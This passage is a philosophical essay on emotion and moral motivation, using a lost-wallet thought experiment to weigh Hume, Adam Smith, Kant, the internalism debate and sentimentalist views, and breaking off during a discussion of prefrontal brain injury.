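# Emotion-based commitment and moral motivation in humans and artificial agents

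## What it means to keep to a value when it costs

Moral motivation is whatever moves an agent to do what it judges to be right. On one old kind of account, people keep promises and help strangers because of emotion: they would feel guilty otherwise, or another person's trouble touches them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century. Immanuel Kant, writing a little later, thought emotion was at best a by-product of moral judgement and at worst a distortion of it. Haidt recounts in *The Moral Emotions* (2003) that psychologists of morality mostly studied reasoning until the 1980s, when research on the emotions began to catch up. Economists have since added a theory of how emotions can hold people to a course of action, and engineers have tried to give artificial agents something similar.

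A woman finds a wallet on a path. It holds 300 euros and a card with an address. Nobody is around, no camera covers the path, and she leaves town the next day. She walks to the address and pushes the wallet through the letterbox with the cash still in it, leaving no note. Economists have run a version of this with real wallets, but here it is a thought experiment that lets us rule out the ordinary explanations of honesty one at a time.

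She gave up 300 euros and half an hour to return the wallet. If it had been empty, her returning it would need little explanation, since that takes only mild goodwill. But because she gave up the money and time, we can't explain her honesty as the most profitable choice at that moment.

It was also unrewarded. People often help others as part of an exchange. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, describes Robert Trivers's idea of reciprocal altruism, in which helping benefits the helper if the two parties are likely to meet again and each drops partners who cheat. But the owner of the wallet cannot return the favour, because he has no way to identify the person who helped him.

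Nobody saw it or can identify the finder, so the finder's reputation is not at stake and there is no punishment to fear. Groups enforce their norms on people they can identify. In Kauppinen's example, someone who refuses food to a visitor where custom requires sharing it risks anything from disapproval to ostracism, while people known to be generous attract partners.

These features often occur separately. A man who keeps to his diet alone in his kitchen is unobserved, but he benefits from better health. A witness who testifies against a powerful employer makes a sacrifice in full public view and may get nothing in return. An experiment that hides its participants from one another, but not from the experimenter, removes only some of the observation. The agent's beliefs also matter. Kauppinen notes that many people have obeyed norms out of fear and awe of a watchful god, and such believers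 thought they were observed even when no other person was present.

Even in the cleanest version of the case, how the finder will feel afterwards can still influence the choice. Haidt imagines a perfectly selfish creature who cooperates only when she expects to gain by it. She would avoid violations that led to punishment, but she would feel no guilt over a harm that only she knew about, so she would keep the 300 euros untroubled. "Unrewarded" therefore has to mean unrewarded from outside. Whether acting to avoid one's own guilt is selfish is a further question.

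The cynic's case gains little from the claim that moral emotions evolved because they benefited the people who had them. Haidt thinks that all of these emotions probably do bring indirect benefits, but Kauppinen warns against confusing the adaptive purpose of a trait with the purposes of the person who has it. The finder may want only that the owner get his money back, even if natural selection favoured people with such wants because the wants benefited them.

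Kauppinen also distinguishes altruistic behaviour, psychological altruism and moral agency. Altruistic behaviour benefits others at some loss or risk to oneself, and worker ants do this by instinct. Psychological altruism requires desiring another's good for its own sake. Moral agency requires acting because one thinks the act is right. One person who finds a wallet might picture the owner's panic and want to end it, while another might feel nothing for the owner but think that keeping the money would be theft. Both return the wallet, so we cannot tell the two apart by their behaviour alone.

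### Three things called commitment

We would naturally say that the finder is committed to honesty. But "committed" has several uses, which John Michael carefully distinguishes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* (2022).

Game theorists use "commitment" for a strategic move in which one agent gives up an option, or attaches a penalty to it, so that another agent will expect her to act in a certain way and adjust. Suppose two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If one pulls off her steering wheel and holds it out of the window, the other can see that only he can swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a subtler example. A kidnapper would like to free his hostage but fears that the hostage will testify. He can't rely on a bare promise of silence, and he can hardly go to court to enforce a contract. So the hostage confesses to another crime and hands over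 the proof, so that testifying would now harm him. The hostage began with a commitment problem, a situation in which an agent would gain by binding itself now to an act that will later be against its interest. One theory holds that emotions solve such problems.

Commitment can also mean a settled resolve. In Michael's example, which follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, Frank cannot choose between the cinema and the theatre. Once he decides on the cinema, he can stop deliberating and work out which metro line to take. If he reopens the question on the platform, he loses the benefit of having decided, though he probably should reopen it if the line turns out to be closed. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, treats resolutions as a special kind of intention that people form partly to defeat contrary desires they expect to have. Someone who unreasonably gives up a resolution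 because of the temptation it was meant to withstand is weak-willed, whereas someone who drops one restaurant for another is merely fickle.

A commitment can also be a lasting attachment. Roger, another of Michael's characters, is committed to birdwatching in that he spends time and money on it and passes up other things he could be doing. He need not have promised anyone that he would. Ruth Chang, in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, discusses a related but deeper kind, the "internal" commitment people make in romantic love. On Chang's view, the special reasons of the relationship rest on this commitment itself, whereas a promise gives someone a reason through an existing norm that promises bind.

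From here on, "commitment" by itself means a disposition to keep to a value or course of action even when abandoning it would benefit the agent more at the moment of choice. This is closest to lasting attachment, but it also requires the attachment to hold against that incentive. Resolve is one thing that might sustain it. The finder of the wallet may have this disposition even though she has made no strategic move, since she has changed nobody's expectations, and has probably never resolved anything about wallets.

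Many philosophers would start instead with promises. In what Michael calls the strict sense, a commitment is an obligation that one person takes on towards another by giving an assurance that the other acknowledges. This explains well why a promise to Sam is owed to Sam in particular. But Michael objects that it does not explain why the obligation motivates anyone, which is the question here.

He also objects that the strict sense is all or nothing. Michael's group asked people to imagine that Polly and Pam have smoked together on a balcony every afternoon, without ever agreeing to, and that one day Polly doesn't appear. Participants put themselves in Pam's place and said how annoyed they would be and whether Polly owed an apology. A longer shared history and more effort on Pam's part both affected the answers. The study measured what people expect of one another in an imagined case, not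 whether Polly would actually turn up on a day when she didn't want to. But the result supports the view that the sense of commitment comes in degrees and can develop without anything being said. The disposition also comes in degrees, since someone who finds and returns 300 euros might not return 30,000.

### What an emotion is

The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emotion* (2018) is a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, and she is ready to run. Her face also changes and her attention narrows to the bear, but the appraisal, the bodily change, the feeling and the readiness to act matter most for moral motivation.

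Theorists mostly agree on this list but disagree about which items are essential. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the main positions and the problems with each. If an emotion is simply a feeling of bodily change, as William James proposed, it is hard to see how fear of a bear can be about the bear. If it is a judgement that something is dangerous, people who fear what they firmly believe is harmless are contradicting themselves, which seems too harsh. If it is a readiness to act, regret and relief are hard to explain, because they concern a past that no action can change. There is no agreed definition, and here "emotion" means an episode in which these parts typically occur together. The dispute matters most where the parts might occur separately, as in a machine that appraised its situation and prepared to act but felt nothing.

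An emotion in this sense is a passing episode, but people also use emotion words for lasting dispositions. In the encyclopedia's example, "Alea fears dogs" means that she tends to feel fear when a dog is near, which can be true even while she is asleep. Likewise, a compassionate person readily feels compassion, whatever she is feeling at the moment.

The person who found the wallet may report that she felt little and just took it back. Emotion may still have played a part, since a disposition to feel guilty may have shaped her habits years ago. But if defenders of emotion attribute every honest act without a feeling to a hidden emotional disposition, no observation could count against their theory. They need separate evidence for claims about dispositions, such as a finding that people who are less prone to guilt behave differently when nobody is watching.

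### The emotions in question

A prosocial emotion tends to move whoever has it to benefit others or honor commitments to them. Haidt uses a wider category, the moral emotions, and treats membership as a matter of degree. An emotion is more moral the more easily it arises in someone with no personal stake, and the more it inclines them to act in ways that benefit other people or the social order. He calls his placement of particular emotions on these two scales highly speculative.

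**Guilt** is the painful emotion people feel when they believe they are responsible for a harm or a wrong. Haidt, relying on a 1994 review by Roy Baumeister and two colleagues, says that it arises overwhelmingly in close relationships, and most strongly when the harm also threatens the bond with the victim. It tends to make people confess, apologise and make amends. Adults feel guilty towards strangers less often and less strongly, which is a small difficulty for using guilt to explain the wallet case.

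A larger difficulty is that guilt follows a wrong, and the finder has not done one. Anticipated guilt, the expectation before acting that one would feel guilty afterwards, could have moved her, and *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* counts it as a potent motive for upholding norms. Even when people do feel guilty, they do not always make amends. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, point out that people do so only if they admit their responsibility to themselves, and that they often avoid this by playing down the damage or disparaging the victim.

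**Shame**, on Miceli and Castelfranchi's account, involves a perceived gap between the self one is and the self one wants to be. They reject both the most common account, on which guilt concerns what one did and shame concerns what one is, and an older one, on which guilt is private and shame is public. On their view, a person can be ashamed of a flaw that is not her fault, and can be ashamed even when she is certain that nobody will ever know. If they are right, someone on the empty path can still feel shame. Shame tends to make people hide or withdraw, though it can also spur them to become what they had hoped to be.

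Some of the evidence for the common account is weaker than it looks. Many studies measure guilt and shame with a questionnaire called the Test of Self-Conscious Affect. Miceli and Castelfranchi observe that its guilt items mostly describe criticism of one's behaviour and a wish to make amends, while its shame items describe criticism of one's whole self and a wish to withdraw. Because the test assumes this distinction, its results can hardly confirm it. According to *The Moralizing Effect*, ordinary speakers also do not consistently separate the two words, so some participants who say they felt guilty may mean shame.

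Many psychologists define empathy as feeling what another person feels because that person feels it. Haidt argues that this makes empathy an ability rather than an emotion, since people can catch another's joy or boredom in the same way. Sharing someone's distress does not reliably lead people to help. Newborns are more upset by another infant's crying than by other equally loud sounds, and some adults who face a suffering victim try to get away.

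**Empathic concern**, which Haidt calls compassion, is feeling for another person's need rather than sharing that person's distress. People feel it when they perceive suffering, most readily in kin or close friends, and it tends to make them want to comfort and help. The owner of the wallet is absent, so the finder would have to imagine his need before she could feel anything for him.

**Gratitude** arises when people see that someone has helped them intentionally and voluntarily, and it prompts them to thank that person and return the favor. Haidt reported in 2003 that a review of the research had found no evidence that gratitude leads people to help anyone except their benefactor. It has no obvious role in the wallet case, unless a stranger once returned the finder's own wallet.

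**Moral anger** is anger at an unjustified wrong to oneself or someone else, and it tends to make people confront or punish the wrongdoer. It can be strong even in people who have nothing at stake. Haidt and John Sabini showed people film clips of injustice and had them rate alternative endings. Viewers were unsatisfied when the victim forgave and grew from the experience. They preferred endings in which the wrongdoers suffered and knew why they were suffering. Anger is therefore prosocial only when it defends other people or keeps cheats in check, and it can do great damage.

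The words "tends to" are important in these definitions. Miceli and Castelfranchi cite research according to which what people do when they feel an emotion depends more on their circumstances than on the kind of emotion.

### Judging, acting and persisting

Suppose that nobody lives at the address on the card. The finder, whose rent is due, takes the wallet home and leaves it on her kitchen table for a week while she looks for the owner. We can ask what makes her judge that keeping the money would be wrong, what makes her set out to return it, and what makes her continue trying on the sixth day. Evidence about one settles little about the others. If an experiment showed that disgusted people condemn theft more harshly, we would learn something about judgement but nothing about who returns wallets.

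Even a clear-headed person can freely and intentionally act against his own judgement of what would be best overall. Philosophers have traditionally called this weakness of will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains. Conversely, an agent may help others without making a moral judgement. Kauppinen notes that chimpanzees sometimes help one another, though they appear to lack moral thought proper.

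Holton shows that keeping to an intention is separate from both making a moral judgement and forming the intention. A man might accept that all the arguments favour giving up meat and still go on eating it. If he has never intended to stop, he fails to act on his judgement, but no resolve has given way. He might instead have vowed many times to stop, only to succumb whenever he sees a rare steak. In that case he makes the same judgement and does form the intention, but he cannot keep to it. A theory of how moral judgements produce intentions would not explain this second kind of failure.

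Pressure makes it harder to keep to a value because it changes what people want. Holton describes someone who judges in advance that it would be best to work this evening, and who also wants to at that point, but knows that when the evening comes he will want something else more. He needs something to keep him to his earlier judgement once his desires change, and emotion is only one candidate. Keeping to a plan is not always sensible, however. Holton's other example is a person who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and finds after one day that the thirst is far worse than he had imagined. Continuing would be mere stubbornness, and an emotion that kept him to his plan would not help him.

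## Whether moral judgement can move people without emotion

Someone who feels nothing for the owner of a lost wallet, but returns it because she thinks that keeping the money would be theft, seems to act on her judgement alone. Many philosophers who follow Hume deny that a belief could move her in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives their argument in a version by Russ Shafer-Landau, who himself rejects both of its premises:

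1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate people nor produce any other state that does.
3. Therefore, moral judgements are not beliefs.

If nobody can make a moral judgement and remain unmoved (the first premise), and a person could hold any belief and remain unmoved (the second), then moral judgements are not beliefs. Non-cognitivists accept this conclusion. They think that "theft is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval and does not describe a fact. On their view, moral judgements move people because anyone who makes one already has an attitude that moves her.

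The first premise starts from ordinary observation. If a man thinks he ought to keep a promise even though a stranger needs his help, he usually feels some pull towards keeping it, and if he changes his mind, the pull usually changes too. But many critics attack the step from "usually" to "necessarily", which is a much stronger claim.

The second premise is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief cannot move someone to act without a desire. A woman who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection may still not take it if she does not care whether she recovers. Defenders of the theory appeal to a difference in what philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, call "direction of fit". A man who believes there is milk in the fridge should give up the belief if he finds none, but if he wants there to be milk, he can keep the desire and go to the shop. Beliefs have to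 fit the world, while desires prompt people to make the world fit them. If no single state can do both, no belief can also be a motive.

Opponents of the Humean view reply to this in several ways. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions the proposal that moral judgements are a third kind of attitude, with features of both belief and desire. Margaret Little argues that one state can have the directions of fit of both a belief and a desire if each concerns a different thing. An honest person, for example, believes that the money ought to go back and, in the same state, wants it to go back. Others concede that every action needs a desire but hold that a moral belief can create one. Brain research has not ruled this out. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, points out that the research may show that desires come before normal actions, but Humeans need to show that desires also come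 before the moral beliefs.

Shafer-Landau describes a student who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, finds the work dull and leaves after a summer as a carpenter. He thinks she enrolled because of a false belief about her own desires. A Humean can answer that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or that she wanted to please her parents. But a Humean can always supply a desire like this. *Moral Motivation*, a post on the philosophy blog Fake Nous, argues that if "desire" covers everything that moves people, including their judgements about what is right, then it is trivially true that all intentional action comes from desire. The claim is false in the ordinary sense of the word, since people sometimes hold back from what they want to do because they think it would be unjust.

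Even if the Humean argument succeeds, it does not show that people need emotion to act morally. Its second premise is about desire, and a desire need not involve an emotional episode. Someone's standing wish to be honest might move her with as little feeling as her wish to lock the front door. To show that emotion is necessary, the argument needs a further claim about what moral desires are like.

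### Hume and Adam Smith on moral feeling

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone cannot move people to act. A merchant adds up his account with someone to learn what sum will pay the debt, but the arithmetic would not affect what he did if he were indifferent to paying. People use reason to find causes and effects, but the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. Reason also cannot hold a passion back, because only an opposing impulse could do that. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

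Hume argues in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that reason alone does not produce moral views, because moral views affect what people do and reason alone cannot. He says that someone who examines a wilful murder will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but will not find its wickedness until she looks into herself and finds a feeling of disapproval. He also compares a child who murders a parent with an oak sapling that grows up and kills the tree it came from. He argues that the relation is the same in both cases, yet nobody blames the sapling, so blame cannot consist in noticing the relation.

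Hume thinks that dislike is moral disapproval only when it comes from considering a person's character in general, apart from our own interests. We can esteem an enemy's courage, for example, even when it harms us. This helps explain how the finder of the wallet can disapprove of keeping the money even though keeping it is in her interests. Her disapproval comes from a viewpoint that leaves those interests out.

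Hume can explain a finder who reports no such feeling, but his explanation weakens the case for emotion. He thinks that some passions are calm, such as kindness to children and a general wish for what is good. These passions "produce little emotion in the mind", and people know them more by their effects than by how they feel, so they mistake them for reason. A passion that calm hardly counts as an emotional episode, so Hume's claim that some passion lies behind every act is compatible with much unemotional honesty. That claim is also as hard to test as any appeal to a hidden emotional disposition.

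Adam Smith says more about unobserved conduct in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thinks people judge themselves by imagining how a fair and impartial spectator would see them. If they can sympathize with their own motives from that viewpoint, they approve of themselves, and otherwise they condemn themselves. They learn to do this by living among others, and someone who grew up alone would have no idea of the beauty or ugliness of his own mind.

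Smith distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to be worthy of it. Someone who wants only praise has a reason to appear honest and hide their wrongs, while someone who wants to be praiseworthy has a reason to return a lost wallet even if nobody will ever praise them. Smith adds that a man who has done something shameful still feels ashamed when he is certain it will stay secret, because he imagines the contempt others would feel if they knew.

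Sympathy for victims plays a small part in Smith's account of why people make sacrifices for others. Smith supposes that an earthquake swallows up China and everyone in it. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow and then sleep soundly, although he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Since his sympathy for them is so feeble, something else must restrain him. Smith calls it "reason, principle, conscience", through which the man sees that he is only one person among many and no better than the rest. But the verdicts of this inner spectator reach him partly as shame and self-approval, so the example doesn't show that reason moves people without emotion. On this view, people's feelings about themselves may matter more than their feelings for others when doing right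 requires a sacrifice.

### Kant's philanthropist

Kant replied that people can do their duty without any inclination to do it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a philanthropist who enjoys making others happy. Kant thinks that the man's conduct deserves praise and encouragement but has no moral worth, because he is doing what he likes. Then grief destroys the man's sympathy for others, though he still has the means to help them. If he makes himself help anyway, simply because it is his duty, Kant thinks that his action has genuine moral worth for the first time.

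Respect for the moral law moves Kant's philanthropist. Kant calls respect a feeling, but he thinks it differs from fear or sympathy because reason itself produces it when a person recognises that the law binds him. In *Moral motivation in early 18th century moral rationalism*, Eggers describes a dispute between "intellectualists" and "affectivists" over what this feeling does. Roughly, intellectualists think that recognising the law moves the will and the feeling is a side effect, while affectivists think that the feeling moves the will. Eggers takes the dispute as a sign that rationalists need not neglect the emotional side of human psychology. If the affectivists are right, Kant and Hume disagree more about where the feeling comes from than about whether people need it.

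Kant used the example of the philanthropist mainly to show what we esteem in a person, and it does not prove that anyone has ever acted as the philanthropist does. A Humean can say that the philanthropist lost his sympathy but kept a calm desire to do his duty. Kant could not refute this by observation, and he admitted that experience never lets us be certain that an act came from duty alone.

Still, the example identifies a weakness in relying on sympathy, which varies with a person's mood and troubles even when their obligations stay the same. If the thought of duty can move people whatever their mood, it is a better basis for commitment. The economist Amartya Sen likewise thinks that people can knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, though he need not share Kant's account of why. But whether the thought of duty still moves a person in deep grief is a question about human psychology,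 and depression suggests that it sometimes does not.

### Amoralists, depression and burnt-out volunteers

The first premise of the Humean argument rests on internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They think moral judgements usually move people because of desires that most people happen to have. David Brink, an externalist, suggests that if sympathy is as deep a part of human nature as Hume thought, moral motivation could be widespread and predictable without being necessary or universal.

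The dispute between internalists and externalists is separate from the one about Humeanism, though people often confuse them. Shafer-Landau is an externalist who thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, though exhaustion or serious depression may stop them from doing so. Michael Smith is an internalist who accepts the Humean theory and still thinks that moral judgements are beliefs. In his view, believing that an act is right means believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A rational person who believes this will come to want to do it.

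Both sides test their views on the amoralist, an imaginary person who sincerely makes moral judgements but is not motivated by them. A second finder, for example, might say that keeping the wallet is wrong, explain why by citing property and the owner's loss, and then pocket the cash without reluctance. Externalists argue that because we can easily conceive of such a person, moral judgement without motivation must be possible.

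Internalists reply that this finder does not really think that keeping the money is wrong. R. M. Hare suggested that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong. An unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was wrong, and mean only that other people call it wrong. But it is hard to see why every amoralist must speak this way. The finder can give the reasons for the rule, and if she thinks that most people are mistaken about other moral questions, she is not just repeating their opinions.

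According to *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, internalists typically expect us to be reluctant to credit an unmoved person with a moral judgement, while externalists expect us to find it conceivable that such a person, an "amoralist", has made one. Both sides rely on the reader's reaction to the same story. Externalists also cite real cases. Bromwich (2013) names psychopaths and people with depression, and others add patients with damage to the front of the brain, though it is disputed whether psychopaths and patients with this damage make genuine moral judgements.

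Depression is in some ways a better test, because we have less reason to doubt that the moral judgement is genuine. Suppose the honest finder becomes depressed during her week of looking for the owner. She still understands everything she did before and thinks she ought to call him. She may despise herself for not calling, but she feels no motivation to do it. It would be strange to say she no longer believes the owner should have his money.

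An internalist could insist that a person who seems unmoved by her moral judgement has some motivation, too faint to notice, but then nothing she did would count against the view. Most internalists instead restrict the claim to people in suitable conditions. Michael Smith restricts it to people who are practically rational, and James Dreier to people who are psychologically normal. Adina Roskies objects that such restrictions can make internalism trivial. If "practically rational" just means wanting to do what one judges best, internalists are saying only that people who want to do what they judge best want to do it. To avoid this, Smith would need an account of rationality that doesn't build in that motivation.

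The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. A woman judges that she ought to work for the sick and the poor, and does so for twenty years. She then decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she still judges that she ought to. She is neither depressed nor irrational, and her past conduct is good evidence that she understands and means what she says. Some internalists respond by loosening the necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation. On "deferred" internalism, a moral judgement can occur without motivation if suitably related judgements come with it, such as those the woman made in earlier years. On a communal version, the related judgements can be those of the people around her.

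These versions may well be true, but they concern what makes a judgement a moral one. They allow a person to judge today that she ought to return a wallet and yet have no motivation to return it. To explain why a particular finder acted, we must then ask, as externalists do, what else in her, besides the judgement, led her to act.

### The fetishism argument

Michael Smith thinks that externalists cannot explain how motivation follows changes in moral judgement without making good people look bad. In his example, Jones thinks that abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible. If Jones is a good and strong-willed person, we expect her to stop protesting. An internalist can say that her new judgement changed her motivation. An externalist has to explain the change by a desire that she had all along and that now leads her to act differently.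 Smith thinks that this can only be a desire to do whatever is right.

Smith argues that good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. If a father helps his daughter only because helping her is right, his concern for her depends on another concern, as a collector's interest in a stamp may depend on his wish to complete the set. Smith calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care about nothing for its own sake except doing what is right.

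The externalists David Copp and Sigrun Svavarsdottir deny that they are committed to this picture, since the father can both want to do right and care directly about other people. Copp adds that a good person may simply be disposed to form a new desire whenever she judges something right, without deriving it from a general desire. Svavarsdottir defends a desire closer to the one Smith criticises. She thinks that a good person wants to be moral, which includes being honest, fair and kind. Such a person need not think "it's the right thing to do" when she comforts someone. Her desire to be moral may lead her to start helping a person whom she then comes to care about directly.

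The replies to Smith seem sufficient. His argument works against someone who cares about nothing except rightness, and externalists need not say that good people are like that. A general desire to do what is right may also be useful when direct concern for others is missing. Kant's philanthropist has lost that concern and helps because it is right. Kant admired him for this, though his motive is very close to what Smith calls a fetish. If the finder of the wallet cannot bring herself to care about an owner she has never met, a wish not to do wrong may be the only thing that leads her to return the money.

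### Whether emotions are part of moral judgements

Some philosophers have tried to defend internalism by arguing that emotion is part of moral judgement. In *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, Sedgwick uses "sentimentalism" for any view on which moral judgement essentially involves feeling in some way. Jesse Prinz defends a strong version, on which moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes. Because emotional attitudes motivate, he argues, moral judgements do too. If he is right, a finder who truly judges that keeping the wallet would be wrong has some emotional attitude against keeping it.

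According to Wang's *In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation* (2023), Prinz holds that a moral judgement expresses a disposition to have emotions. This disposition may stay dormant until something triggers it, so people need not feel anything whenever they make a moral judgement. In Prinz's example, someone who claims to value equality but is never outraged by sex discrimination does not sincerely value it.

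Linda Zagzebski thinks only some moral judgements require emotion. In her view, people can make on-the-spot judgements such as "that was rude" or "he is pitiful" only if they feel offended or feel pity. They may feel only a faint copy of the emotion when they use the same words about something they remember or have heard about, and nothing when they use abstract words such as "right", "wrong" and "duty". The judgement that matters most in the wallet case, that it would be wrong to keep a stranger's money, is of this abstract kind, so on her view it is among those least guaranteed to motivate people.

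Some sentimentalists cannot use the argument. Sedgwick describes a version of sentimentalism in which judging an act wrong means believing that guilt would be a fitting response to it. A person could believe that guilt was fitting and feel none, just as she could agree that a joke was funny without laughing.

Prinz supports his first premise with experiments. Brain imaging suggests that people enter emotional states when they make moral judgements, and people judge some wrongs more harshly when researchers have made them feel disgust. He also cites a study in which participants read about two people who smoke marijuana. One says smoking it is wrong but feels no guilt and has nothing against others who do it. The other says it is not wrong but feels guilty and disapproves of people who smoke it. Most participants thought only the second really believed it was wrong.

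This evidence doesn't establish the premise. Emotions might accompany or influence moral judgements without being parts of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would be unsurprising for people to have feelings about something as important to human welfare as morality. The marijuana study shows when ordinary people say that someone has a moral belief, but they could be wrong about what a moral belief is. Kauppinen also notes that researchers disagree about how much feeling contributes to moral judgement, compared with other kinds of unconscious thinking and with conscious reasoning.

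Sabine Doring argues in *Seeing What to Do* that emotions are a kind of perception that involves feeling. In her view, they can justify an action as well as cause it because they represent the world as being a certain way. She thinks emotion can explain how the reasons that justify an action come to move people, and that neither the Humean nor the Kantian account can.

Corns and Cowan (2021), in *Moral motivation and the affective appeal*, dispute the second premise, that emotions motivate. They accept that feeling is important in explaining moral motivation, but doubt that this makes internalism any better supported or less controversial. According to Wang, they argue that emotions typically feel pleasant or unpleasant, and that such states can occur without any motivation. They cite research on addiction that separates "liking" from "wanting". Nicotine gives little euphoria, yet smokers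 crave it intensely. A drug that blocked dopamine reduced patients' craving for amphetamines without changing how pleasant they said the amphetamines were. If wanting and liking depend on different systems in the brain, a person could in principle have a pleasant or unpleasant feeling about an act without being motivated to do or avoid it.

Corns and Cowan add two everyday cases. A woman knows that she tends to feel guilty after nights out, although she has done nothing wrong, and her guilt no longer affects what she does. A man who has watched too much terrible news despairs about the world and so does nothing to improve it.

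Wang replies that the research on liking and wanting does not count against Prinz or Zagzebski, because neither claims that emotions motivate by being pleasant or unpleasant. Both draw on the psychologist Nico Frijda, who held that an emotion is a readiness to act in a certain way, which tends to take control of attention and body. A man who is furious at an insult stops what he was doing, recalls earlier offences, tenses his muscles and is ready to hit someone. How unpleasant he finds his anger is a separate matter. Wang's reply seems right, and it answers the objection from addiction, provided that we accept Frijda's account of emotion. An opponent who thinks of guilt mainly as a painful feeling will not accept that account.

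Wang then fills a gap in the original argument. Even if guilt or compassion makes a person ready to act, we still need to know why it should move her to do the very thing she judges right. Wang answers that each emotion has a goal, and the judgement specifies a way of reaching it. Compassion aims at helping, and someone who judges that she ought to give to charity has worked out one way to help. In another example, a manager called Jackie must choose whom to promote and likes a candidate who is not the best. The thought of favouring him disgusts her. Disgust aims at avoidance, and judging the candidates on their work alone is a way to avoid favouring him.

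However, Jackie could avoid favouritism equally well by handing the decision to a colleague. Her disgust rules out one option, but she has to reason to choose among the others. Zagzebski admits this when she says that practical reason has to shape what an emotion leads people to do. Wang's premise that the act someone judges right will necessarily serve the goal of her emotion is also too strong, since people can be mistaken about what helps. A safer premise would be that she thinks the act will serve that goal.

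Wang says that the guilty partygoer's guilt does motivate her but that other motives outweigh it, because the partygoer has to plan in advance to ignore it. But in the case as Corns and Cowan describe it, she may have made no plans and may just know that the guilt is unwarranted. Wang thinks that the despairing man's despair also motivates him, to withdraw and recover, and that his judgement that he ought to campaign expresses another emotion, perhaps compassion, which his despair currently overpowers. That is plausible for someone who is still upset by the news, but less so for someone who has become numb to it, because then the only evidence of compassion is that the theory requires it.

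Wang concludes that a moral judgement contains a disposition to feel an emotion, and that the judgement necessarily motivates if this disposition becomes an actual emotion. This is much weaker than ordinary internalism, because a person whose disposition stays dormant can make a sincere judgement and remain unmoved. Wang applies this to white-collar crime. An employee who would be outraged by a violent robbery may feel nothing about insider trading because he never meets the people he harms, so firms and governments need other ways to deter him.

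### Some motivation and enough motivation

Even if internalism is true, it implies only that the finder's judgement gives her some motivation to return the wallet, however weak. She will return it, if nothing else weighs with her, only when this motivation is stronger than her temptation to keep the 300 euros. If her rent is due, the temptation grows, and internalism does not imply that her motivation to return the wallet grows too. An externalist can deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate and still think that they motivate most people strongly.

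The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers take no position on how strong moral motivation is, except that they apparently all reject the idea that it ordinarily overrides everything else. Plato, as J. L. Mackie read him, thought that anyone who truly knew the Good would pursue it whatever else he wanted, and for that reason was willing to trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. Wang's example of an ordinary infidelity casts doubt on Plato's view. Sally judges that it would be wrong to cheat on her partner but has an affair with a colleague anyway. Her judgement may have made her avoid the colleague for weeks and feel guilty later. An internalist can count all of this as motivation, even though it did not prevent the affair.

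Moral judgements themselves may help people resist temptation. Campbell (2012), in *Breakdown of Morality*, argues that we can understand moral judgements in terms of strategies that keep motivation stable by reducing the freedom of action that people have or think they have. Someone who finds money and tells herself that she can't keep it may stop comparing it with her rent. But people do reconsider such decisions, and then they need a motive that is strong at that moment.

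Hume observed that calm passions can defeat violent ones, and he called people strong-minded if their calm passions usually prevail. He thought that the outcome depends on the person's "general character or present disposition", and that everyone sometimes gives in to violent passions. A calm wish to be honest may therefore be enough to make some people return lost property but not others, and the same person may return it on one day but keep it when the rent is due.

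## People whose moral emotions are impaired

Most people have both a calm wish to be honest and ordinary feelings of guilt and concern for others, so when they return a lost wallet, it is hard to tell which motivated them. Some people have lost much of their guilt and concern through brain injury, and others seem never to have had much. Suppose one of these people finds a wallet, says sincerely that keeping it would be wrong, and keeps it. If he judges the case just as someone who returns it does, and differs only in his emotions, then emotion seems to supply the motivation he lacks.

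This inference assumes that his emotions are weak, that his judgement is normal, and that he doesn't differ from her in some other way that affects conduct, such as impulse control. Even if all this holds, an injury could weaken both emotion and motivation without one causing the other.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The best-known injuries of this kind affect the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker in Vermont, probably damaging this area. He reportedly became rash, vulgar and childish, though May, Workman and colleagues, in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, warn that there is little reliable evidence about him. Researchers know more about a patient called EVR, who lost part of both frontal lobes. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and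 Normativity*, recounts that he could still reason well but couldn't hold a job and needed two hours to get ready for work. On some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair.

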